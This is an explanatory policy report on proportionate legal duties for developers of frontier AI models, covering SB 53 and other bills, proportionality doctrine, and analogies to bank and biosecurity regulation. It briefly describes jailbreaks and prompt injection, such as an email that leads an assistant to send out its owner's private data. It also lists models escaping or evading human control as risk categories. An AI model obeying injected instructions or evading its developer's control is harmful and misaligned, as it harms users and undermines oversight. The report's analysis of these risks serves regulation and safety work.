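# Proportionate Accountability for AI Models That Pose Significant Risks to Public Safety

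## The two questions: which models, and how much accountability

Proportionate accountability is an approach to AI regulation that places the heaviest legal duties on developers of the most dangerous models and few or none on developers of ordinary ones. The danger at issue is limited to mass casualties or very large-scale damage that a model helps cause through misuse or accident. Most AI models could not contribute to such harm. Any law on the subject therefore has to settle which models pose a significant risk to public safety and how much their developers' duties should increase with the risk. Legislators in the European Union, several US states and Congress have worked on both questions since 2023, and their answers differ.

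Many harms from AI fall outside this report's subject. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who helped run workshops on regulating advanced AI in the summer of 2023, pointed out that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems. Rules for those systems would do little about these problems.

### From training to release

These laws deal with foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and usable for many different tasks. To make one, a developer trains a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), on text, computer code and often images. In the first stage, the network is usually trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make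 similar predictions more accurate. The total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in FLOP, is the model's training compute, and several laws use it to decide which models to cover. In a second, shorter stage, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and to decline certain requests.

Training an AI model produces a set of weights, stored as computer files. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

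Developers test a model during training and again at the end. Some tests measure general skill, while others look for dangerous capabilities, which are things the model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. For example, a tester might compare how far a novice gets towards a biological weapon with the model and with a search engine alone. Specialists call the difference uplift. The company's own staff may already be using the model during this testing. Such internal use can begin well before public release, and some models may never leave the company.

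Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give people access through a chatbot or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can then watch for abuse, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

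Developers may discover a foundation model's dangerous abilities late, because they don't program its abilities line by line. A model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data, but individual skills improve much less regularly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed to sudden gains in tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers dispute this pattern, and part of it may come from how people score the tests. Either way, a foundation model might perform too many different tasks for anyone to test them all.

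Abilities can also grow when the weights stay the same. Users discovered that language models did much better on some problems when asked to reason step by step. A model with a calculator and a search engine outperforms the same model without them. Customers can go further and fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on data they choose. Discoveries about a model may also come late. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. A test result therefore describes a model as the testers used it at the time, with the tools and prompts they had.

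### A definition built on danger

Toner and Fist described the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues as the main existing proposal for regulating frontier AI. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies. They defined frontier AI models as foundation models so capable that they might have dangerous abilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". By severe they meant significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. They gave four examples:

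- enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon
- producing highly persuasive disinformation, fitted to each individual, with little instruction from the user
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- escaping human control through deception

The important word in the definition is "might". Most of the duties that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, especially testing, have to apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. If the definition covered only models proven to be dangerous, the duty to test would apply only after the tests had been done. The drawback is that the definition will also cover models that turn out to be harmless. As a first filter, Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking at models that exceed the state of the art, which very large training compute might help identify.

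The definition also leaves out some models that are plainly dangerous. Researchers once had a narrow drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The definition excludes this system because it is not a foundation model. The paper's reasoning is that a person who builds such a narrow tool intends the harm or at least foresees it, and that more targeted law suits such cases better. That division of labour is defensible, but it means that "frontier" and "dangerous" are different classes even under a definition based on danger. The paper also concedes that the definition's wording is too imprecise for a statute.

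Toner and Fist distinguished two meanings of "frontier model". It can mean a model at or beyond the current cutting edge, or any model above a certain level of risk. A model that leads the field today will be ordinary in a few years and will no longer fit the first meaning, but it will still fit the second because it can still do the same things. Anderljung and colleagues used the second meaning. Toner and Fist thought the first more workable, because uncertainty is greatest at the cutting edge and governments most need to see what is happening there. Each later law has used its own definition, so the term's legal meaning depends on the law in question.

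### Three difficulties and three building blocks

Anderljung and colleagues argued that three problems set frontier models apart from most other software. The first, unexpected capabilities, results from how developers make the models. It matters for law because much AI regulation applies to particular settings, such as policing or power grids. If a danger can surface anywhere among millions of users, rules for a few sensitive sectors will not cover it.

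Models can also be misused after deployment. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. In a related attack, prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. For example, text in an email can lead an AI assistant to send out its owner's private data. Better training may reduce these failures, but part of the problem is that developers often cannot tell how text will be used. The same paragraph can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign, so filters strict enough to stop the propaganda will also hinder the newsletter.

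Proliferation is the third problem. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to build but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Capabilities spread when a developer publishes a model's weights, someone steals them, or a rival reproduces the result. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. A freely available equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about two years to appear. The authors warned that these examples might not be typical. They also valued open release, which lowers costs and lets academics study large models, helping the public hold developers to account. They argued for restraint only with the most capable models.

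According to the 2023 paper, deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities as severe as those it was concerned with. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations because the models were so effective at cyber offence and defence, and that these organisations were using the time to patch their systems. At least the cyber example is therefore no longer remote. The restriction also shows that a developer can still act on a danger it finds before wide release, provided it has kept the weights private.

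To meet the three problems, Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks:

- Standards: experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives work out what safe development requires, and revise it often. Some of these standards may later become law.
- Visibility: regulators learn what developers are doing, through disclosure, monitoring, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- Compliance: someone makes sure that developers meet the standards, by means that run from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority with power to fine, to a licence for releasing a model or even for training one.

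The blocks depend on one another. An authority cannot enforce standards that nobody has written, and it will write poor ones if it knows little about the industry. The paper predicted that self-regulation would fall short, but it reserved licences, the heaviest tool, for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It warned that hasty rules might lock in immature practices, burden safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead.

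That last worry applies to the paper itself, since some of its authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Three of the others, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, called such suspicion "healthy" in a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*. They also argued that the rules would affect only a handful of rich companies, because a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone. This answers the fear that paperwork would overwhelm small firms today, but it is less reassuring for a firm that hopes to build frontier models later.

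### What accountability means

Accountability is a duty to answer to someone for one's conduct, with consequences when the answer is missing, false or unsatisfactory. One can judge whether a rule creates accountability by asking who must answer, to whom, about what, and what happens otherwise. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, easily meets this test. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers would report critical safety incidents to a federal Under Secretary, and violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million each per day.

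Being accountable is different from being careful, because a company may test its models thoroughly and guard its weights well without having to explain any of this to anyone.

Voluntary schemes are the harder cases. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). In September six firms signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have since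 agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

On paper, these arrangements make companies answerable to someone but impose no legal consequences. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, a company may in practice find a request from the White House hard to refuse. But the company would still lack the published criteria and right of appeal that a statute can provide, and the public would have no assurance that the next administration would keep making such requests.

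### The instruments, from light to heavy

Legislators have five main instruments for making developers answer. In rough order of burden they are:

- Disclosure: the developer publishes or files information, such as its safety framework (its written policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results). California's SB 53 rests largely on this, as the office of Sen. Scott Wiener set out in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.
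- Incident reports: the developer tells an authority when something has gone seriously wrong. This asks more of a company, which has to notice its failures and then admit them.
- Outside audit: an independent verifier examines the models, or checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The company must let strangers in.
- Prior approval or stop orders: an official decides whether a model may go out, or orders a halt. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call, in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
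- Liability: the developer pays for harm that its model has done, usually after a court case.

The order of the strictest measures is debatable. Prior approval delays every covered release, including harmless ones, while liability costs a developer little unless someone is harmed. Liability comes last here because the amount has no natural limit, and a catastrophe could produce claims that exceed the company's value. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether liability should complement regulation or might sometimes replace it.

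In 2023 Toner and Fist thought only the lightest measures were ready for use. They favoured a register of large models, with developers reporting their compute, test results and safety practices to a regulator. Compulsory tests and licences seemed premature to them because experts had not agreed on what to test and agencies lacked the staff. The state laws enacted since then have mostly been light too. Sexton summarises California's and New York's as requiring transparency reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Congress is now considering much stronger measures. Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal bills in December 2026, none of which has passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

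### Chronology

US federal policy changed direction during these years. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, contrasts President Biden's 2023 order, which stressed risk and safety, with the Trump administration's early efforts to remove regulation that it saw as an obstacle to winning a race with China. The states continued to legislate, and the Senate voted not to stop them, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. From June 2026 the administration turned towards oversight. The table includes drafts and failed bills because later laws often borrowed from them.

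| Date | Law, bill or order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (US) | President Biden signs it; President Trump revokes it in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | AI Act (EU) | Enters into force, with duties phased in over later years |
| September 2024 | SB 1047 (California) | Governor vetoes it |
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (US) | Senate removes it from a budget bill, 99–1 |
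| September 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Governor signs it |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduce it |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act (New York) | Governor signs it |
| May 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois) | Legislature passes it |
| June 2026 | Executive order on voluntary review before release (US) | President Trump signs it |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (US) | Sponsors release a discussion draft |
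| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (US) | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduce it; Trahan later revises it |
| September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" executive order and accord (US) | President Trump signs the order; six firms join the accord |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft federal bill (US) | *Politico* publishes the leaked text |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act (US) | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer release a discussion draft |
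| December 2026 | MONITOR Act (US) | Senator Schiff introduces it |

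## What it means for duties to be proportionate

Lawyers use proportionality to limit how far a government may burden people or firms in pursuit of a legitimate aim. A proportionate measure passes three tests:

- Suitability: the measure can help to achieve the aim.
- Necessity: no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well.
- No excess: the burden is not too great for what the measure achieves.

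*Principle of Proportionality* (Remien, 2012) quotes a 1989 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice named all three. In its decisions, the Court relies mostly on necessity. For example, Germany once reserved the name "beer" for drinks brewed to its purity law. The Court held in 1987 that a label describing the product could protect consumers just as well. In many other cases, it has found a ban unjustified because a duty to inform would have been enough.

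The Court is also wary of rules that make firms ask permission. A government may require prior approval only where a later check would come too late to be effective. Officials must then apply objective criteria that firms know beforehand, and firms must be able to appeal.

If a country required official approval before the release of any powerful AI model, a developer that kept its model on its own servers could argue that approval is unnecessary because officials can inspect the model after release and order its withdrawal. This argument is weaker if serious harm could happen within days, and it fails for an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

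The Court applies the test more strictly to national governments that restrict trade within the EU than to the EU legislature. It overturns the legislature's choices only when they are "manifestly inappropriate", a standard it used in a 1994 dispute over banana imports, whereas the national governments must prove their case with facts and analysis. A developer would therefore struggle to overturn the EU's AI Act as disproportionate, but might succeed against an extra national rule. US courts apply no general proportionality test to business regulation, so in American debates proportionality is mainly a standard for legislators.

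The legal test of proportionality rules out only excessive duties, but as a policy goal, proportionality also requires that a duty be strong enough for the danger it is meant to control.

### Risk-based, light-touch and precautionary rules

Three other terms often appear alongside "proportionate", and each means something different.

A risk-based law uses risk to decide who carries which duties, but it can still be disproportionate. For example, a law could correctly identify the ten most dangerous models and then wastefully require their developers to file a thousand pages that nobody reads.

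Duties are light-touch if they require little of developers, whatever the risk. Asking every developer for a one-page form is light-touch, but it would be plainly inadequate for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

A government that takes a precautionary approach acts on a plausible danger before anyone has shown that the danger is real. Precaution can support anything from a reporting duty to a ban, so it does not settle how heavy a duty should be.

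One proposal can combine all of these. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) says the systems of the time posed too little danger to justify restrictive rules. As a precaution, it still calls for binding duties on risk management and reporting, because nobody knew what later systems would be able to do. The proposal is also partly risk-based, since the duties would at first apply only to well-resourced developers of highly capable systems, and the duties themselves are fairly light.

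### The argument for scaled duties

The case for making duties rise with danger rests on four premises:

1. Duties cost something.
2. Expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, differs greatly between models.
3. Regulators can estimate the difference in time to act on it.
4. Heavier duties reduce more risk.

If all four hold, a scaled rule does better than a uniform one, which wastes effort on harmless models or does too little about dangerous ones.

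Few people dispute the first premise outright. Developers have to hire staff, run tests and accept delays, and some of the burdens are less obvious. Toner and Fist noted that forced disclosure can give away valuable intellectual property, and that publishing security practices can help attackers. These burdens may be trivial for the largest developers, which spend billions on computing, but they also fall on others. Users wait longer for useful products, and the regulator has to read whatever it demands. The Tony Blair Institute paper argued that a broad regime would be infeasible for so widespread a technology, given the government's limited resources.

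The second premise is clearly true at the extremes. A spam filter, for example, will not help anyone cause an epidemic. But harm also depends on who uses a model, for what, and with which other software, so two copies of one model can carry very different risks. Capability still limits how much a model can contribute to mass-casualty harm. If even an expert cannot extract meaningful help with a weapon from a model, the circumstances of its use matter much less. A law could therefore sort models by capability first and leave most questions about particular uses to sector regulators.

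The third premise is the weakest. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that experts disagree about how probable severe harms are and that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Defenders of scaled duties can answer that regulators need only rank risks roughly, which is easier than estimating their probability. Regulators can also start with duties that generate evidence. Toner and Fist suggested that developers first report the assessments they already run, which regulators could turn into specific requirements over time. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and wanted policymakers to be able to change both the metric and its cutoff value. These answers work well for models that a developer can withdraw, but less well for open-weight models,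 which can't be withdrawn if the estimate arrives after release.

Critics of the fourth premise point out that a heavy duty can produce paperwork without improving safety, or drive developers to avoid the duty. Toner and Fist gave the example that companies might respond to onerous rules for clusters of advanced chips by training on scattered or older chips, which would be harder to oversee. They thought security against model theft was the closest to ready of the duties that go beyond reporting to a regulator, because standards from other kinds of software already fit it well.

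The argument can still work with a weaker fourth premise. If an audit removes the same fraction of the risk from every model, it will prevent far more expected harm from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. The premise fails only if duties work much worse on the most dangerous models. That could happen if, for instance, those models had new abilities that auditors did not know how to test.

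### A break-even example

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year. An annual audit that halves the probability saves $5 million a year on average, so it breaks even if it costs $5 million.

In general, an audit is worth its cost when

*r × p × L > c*

where *r* is the fraction of the risk that the audit removes, *p* is the yearly probability of the loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the yearly cost. Here is what happens when the estimate of *p* is wrong by a factor of ten and everything else stays the same:

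| True yearly probability | Expected loss without the audit | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $50 million | $45 million gain |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million | zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million loss |

If the true probability is ten times higher than estimated, the audit saves far more than it costs, but if it is ten times lower, the audit costs ten times what it saves. Because the formula multiplies *r*, *p* and *L*, a tenfold error in the audit's effectiveness or in the size of the loss has the same effect. Errors that large are easy to make for catastrophes that have never happened. Setting a numerical risk threshold does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to estimate the probability to compare it with the threshold.

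This kind of uncertainty favors the audit. If a regulator thinks the three probabilities in the table are equally likely, their average is 0.37%, or about 1 in 270. The audit's expected saving is then $18.5 million, well above its cost. Most of that saving comes from the highest estimate, because skipping the audit would carry a large expected loss if that estimate were right. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100, and otherwise no risk, the audit still breaks even.

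That result favours precaution, but critics can fairly object that the same arithmetic would justify almost any duty, since anyone can imagine a large enough loss and attach a small probability to it. A regulator who relies on the high estimate should therefore have some evidence for it, such as test results or a detailed account of how the harm would happen. Critics who are confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 also need evidence, because that is a strong claim too.

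It matters to sort models by risk before imposing duties. Using the same figures, suppose there are 100 models, five with a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious harm each year and 95 with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Auditing all of them costs $500 million and saves about $298 million, a net loss of $202 million. Auditing only the five most dangerous costs $25 million and saves $250 million, a net gain of $225 million.

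If screening to find those five costs $200,000 per model, the scheme still comes out $205 million ahead. If the test misses two of the five, the gain falls to $115 million. Imperfect screening can therefore do better than both a uniform duty and no duty, provided that it catches a reasonable share of the dangerous models. Even when legislators know little, they can require cheap tests of many models and reserve expensive duties for those that the tests flag.

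### Capital surcharges for the largest banks

Bank regulation has a graded system of numerical requirements. When a very large bank fails, it can bring down others, so regulators require such banks to hold extra capital. Capital is funding from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress required standards for large banks to become stricter with size and risk.

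The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal for reform, sets out how the existing US system works:

1. A large bank reports data in five equally weighted categories: size, ties to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity.
2. For each of twelve indicators within these categories, the bank divides its own figure by a worldwide total for the largest banks. It multiplies the result by the indicator's weight and by 10,000, then adds up the points. A bank with 2% of the worldwide total on every indicator scores 200.
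3. A bank with 130 points or more counts as a global systemically important bank.
4. That bank calculates a second score, in which its reliance on short-term market funding takes the place of how hard its services would be to replace. Each score corresponds to a surcharge, and the higher surcharge applies.
5. The surcharge starts at 1.0% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. It mostly rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points. A bank that lacks the extra capital faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

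The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, publishes a list of global systemically important banks each year. Their capital surcharges rise to 3.5% in the top group (FSB, 2025). The 2026 list has 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the second-highest group and none in the highest, as the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up a group this year and Japan's MUFG moved down one, so a bank's surcharge can rise or fall as the bank changes.

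Bank regulators can measure assets, debts and trades in common units, and they receive the figures every quarter. AI regulators have no comparable unit for danger. They can measure a model's training compute or count its users, but they cannot tell from those figures how much the model would help someone attack a power grid. Bank regulators also know that their main remedy, requiring another billion dollars of capital, lets a bank absorb another billion dollars of losses, but nobody can say how many attacks another month of testing an AI model would prevent.

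Even so, the banks argue about the measurements. The US rule currently divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, so a bank with more such assets gets a lower score for the same funding. The Federal Reserve wants to stop dividing by risk-weighted assets. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support it, according to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026).

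Fixed numbers also go out of date. The second US score uses multipliers unchanged since 2015, so it rises with inflation and economic growth. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined second scores of the eight US banks that pay the surcharge rose by 18%, while their first scores fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve attributes some of the increase to the method rather than to greater danger. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six US banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the international rules in December 2026, and that the gap was the largest on record. The proposed reform would tie the multipliers to the size of the US economy. An AI law that sets a threshold in FLOP or dollars will need a similar way to update it.

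### The strictest tier for biological agents

US law on dangerous microbes and toxins is closer to AI regulation in its subject, because the main fear is deliberate misuse. It is also much less mathematical:

1. The health and agriculture departments keep lists of "select agents and toxins". A laboratory must register before it may hold one. It must also name a responsible official, whom the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines as someone with the authority to ensure compliance.
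2. The departments review the lists every two years and can remove agents as well as add them.
3. They place the most dangerous agents in Tier 1, which includes the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax.
4. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must meet extra security requirements. They have to assess staff before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards.

The departments created Tier 1 in 2012, following an executive order. According to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), the tier covers agents with "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse" and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. The agriculture department explained in a companion rule, the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*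 (2012), that tiers let it fit security measures to the agents that pose the greatest risk.

This definition contains no probability or dollar figure. Officials ranked the agents by judgement, using what scientists knew about them. The example suggests that a graded law can work with a ranking alone.

But the ranking was easier to make than one for AI models would be. A laboratory can identify a microbe by its genetic sequence, and scientists have studied many of the most dangerous ones for decades, often in real outbreaks. Laboratories keep the agents in particular freezers, so a regulator can list the buildings that hold them and the people who have access. The list of agents also changes slowly enough for a review every two years. AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few months, and a model's abilities can change when a user adds tools or trains it further. Once a model's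 weights are public, no regulator can list everyone who has them.

The comparison is closer before a developer releases a model's weights, because the weights are on known servers and the developer can control which employees have access. Checks on those employees, like the checks on Tier 1 laboratory staff, wouldn't require anyone to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Bunching below a line, and smooth scales

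When duties increase in steps, firms have a reason to stay just below the next threshold, a behavior called bunching. The US requirement to report financial transactions above $10,000, for example, has led many people and businesses to split large transactions into smaller ones. Toner and Fist pointed to this example and expected AI developers to look for similarly creative ways to count compute if strict duties depended on it.

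The Federal Reserve has observed that banks' second scores also tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at the end of the year. Many of the indicators are measured only on 31 December, so a bank can shrink some of its positions for that date and rebuild them in January. One study cited in the proposal found that US banks subject to the surcharge cut their holdings of privately negotiated derivatives at year end more than other banks did.

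Bunching is a problem only when the measured quantity falls but the danger doesn't. If a bank permanently simplifies its business to avoid a higher surcharge, the rule has worked as intended. Similarly, a developer that drops a dangerous ability from a model to avoid an audit has made the public safer, but moving some of its compute to a separate set of accounts would leave the danger unchanged.

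To remedy this, the Federal Reserve proposes that banks report averages of daily or monthly figures for many indicators, which would make a brief dip at year end much less useful. It would also narrow the second score's bands to 20 points each, with the surcharge rising by 0.1 percentage points per band. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets whose surcharge depends on its second score, going from 329 to 330 points would require another $1 billion in capital, compared with $5 billion under the current rule. The Fed expected to complete the reform "shortly", according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

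Wide bands make planning easier than smoother scales do, because a firm can grow a little without any change in its duties. The Fed gave much the same reason when it chose wide bands in 2015. *Banks fear G-Sib tweak will increase capital volatility* reports that some senior bankers complained of "death by one thousand cuts" when the Fed first proposed small steps.

For AI, a regulator could smoothly scale duties such as the hours of outside testing, the frequency of reports or the fee that pays for supervision. Other duties, such as getting approval before release, either apply or do not. A law could use a smooth scale for the first group and a few clear steps for the second.

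A smooth scale also needs a score that tracks danger reasonably well across its whole range. With tiers, regulators only have to judge which side of a line a model falls on, and they can sometimes do that with a few tests and expert judgement, as the health department did with microbes. If they built a smooth scale today, they would probably have to base it on something easy to count, such as compute or revenue. Developers' duties would then be finely graded by a quantity only loosely related to the harm.

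## Which harms count, and how likely they must be

A law aimed at mass casualties and very large damage has to state how many casualties, how much damage, and how much the model must have contributed. California, New York and Illinois do this in their definitions of "catastrophic risk", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical". California's definition is in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended RAISE Act.

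Under these laws, large developers must explain how they look for and reduce catastrophic risks. They need not do so for harms outside the legal definition, so a small change in its wording can affect what a company tests for.

### The definition in SB 53

In the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a catastrophic risk has six elements:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
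- It comes from a developer's work on a frontier model, which here means a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The work may be developing, storing, using or deploying the model.
- That work would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or property damage or loss above $1 billion.
- The harm arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

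The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers usually call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is big enough to affect a sensible decision. A danger that nobody could have anticipated is therefore outside the definition until someone discovers it. This leaves a gap because the abilities of AI models are often discovered late.

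The list of activities covers the time before release. "Storage" can include the risk that someone steals the weights from a company's servers, and "use" includes cases where only the company's own staff run the model.

A harm meets the casualty threshold if it could kill or seriously injure at least 51 people, and serious injuries count the same as deaths. A chemical release that could leave 60 people with lasting lung damage counts even if it would kill nobody. An attack that could kill at most 45 people counts only if it could also seriously injure at least six others or destroy over $1 billion of property.

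Damage to intangible property can count, but a fall in the value of shares does not, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes. Without that exception, a badly received product launch could qualify as a catastrophe, since a very large company can lose $1 billion of market value in a morning.

A harm counts only if the model does something on a closed list, however large the harm is. If an unsupervised model burned down an empty warehouse district, the fire would not count, because arson is not on the list.

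Cyberattacks directed by people are a more important omission. If a criminal gang guides a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, a human is overseeing the model, so the attack does not fit the second route. It does not fit the first route either, which covers four kinds of weapon but not cyber weapons. The phrase about evading a developer's control more naturally describes a model acting against the wishes of the people in charge, though a prosecutor might argue that it also covers a jailbroken model. The state definitions are therefore weak on the danger that led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict their latest models in 2026.

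SB 53 also excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### How other bills draw the lines

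The state laws replaced broader proposals. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, and an early print of the RAISE bill in the New York Legislature both used the term "critical harm". The final version of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow the definition in California's SB 53. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of that definition, with a few changes.

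| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Early RAISE bill | SB 53, final RAISE Act, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | $500 million or more | $1 billion or more | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes | Yes |
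| Cyberattack directed by a person | Yes, if the model gives precise instructions and the target is critical infrastructure | Only if human intervention is limited | No | Yes, if the model helps with a "cyber weapon" in a way not publicly available |
| Crimes by the model itself | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft; also any cyberattack | Murder, assault, extortion, theft; also any cyberattack |
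| Other harms of similar severity | Yes | No | No | No |

SB 1047 was broader than SB 53 in most respects, but its weapons clause counted only mass casualties. That clause would not have covered a radioactive device that made a port unusable for years but killed almost nobody, whereas under SB 53 the property loss is enough. SB 1047 might still have covered the damage to the port through its last clause, on other grave harms of comparable severity. Such a clause can cover dangers that legislators did not think of, but developers cannot know in advance what it covers.

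New York's final act widened the early bill's coverage by lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 51, but narrowed it by adding the single-incident requirement. The early bill also covered models acting with "limited" human intervention, while the final act covers only those acting with no meaningful human oversight. If an employee glances at an AI agent's work once an hour, the agent probably fits the first description, but the developer could argue that it does not fit the second.

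SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures with inflation each year. The definition in SB 53 uses a fixed figure, so as prices rise it will gradually cover smaller losses in real terms.

### When a model has contributed enough

Suppose a trained microbiologist could make a biological weapon alone in two years, but makes one in six months with a model's help and uses it to kill 200 people. Has the model contributed enough for the law to count those deaths?

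Lawyers often use a "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the factor in question. If the microbiologist would have succeeded without the model, then under a strict version of this test the model doesn't count as a cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats the test as a minimum, and warns that on its own it could also include a huge number of cases where a model made only a marginal difference.

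Under SB 53, the test is instead whether the contribution was material. Saving an expert 18 months probably is material, partly because the police have less time to discover a quicker plot. The early RAISE bill would probably have given the same result, since it counted a human attacker's harm if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". Under an early version of SB 1047, the test was whether the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. A court could decide the microbiologist's case either way under that wording.

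Some companies use a narrower test. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites Meta's framework in describing an approach that tests whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A developer using this test could disregard the microbiologist, who has another way to succeed.

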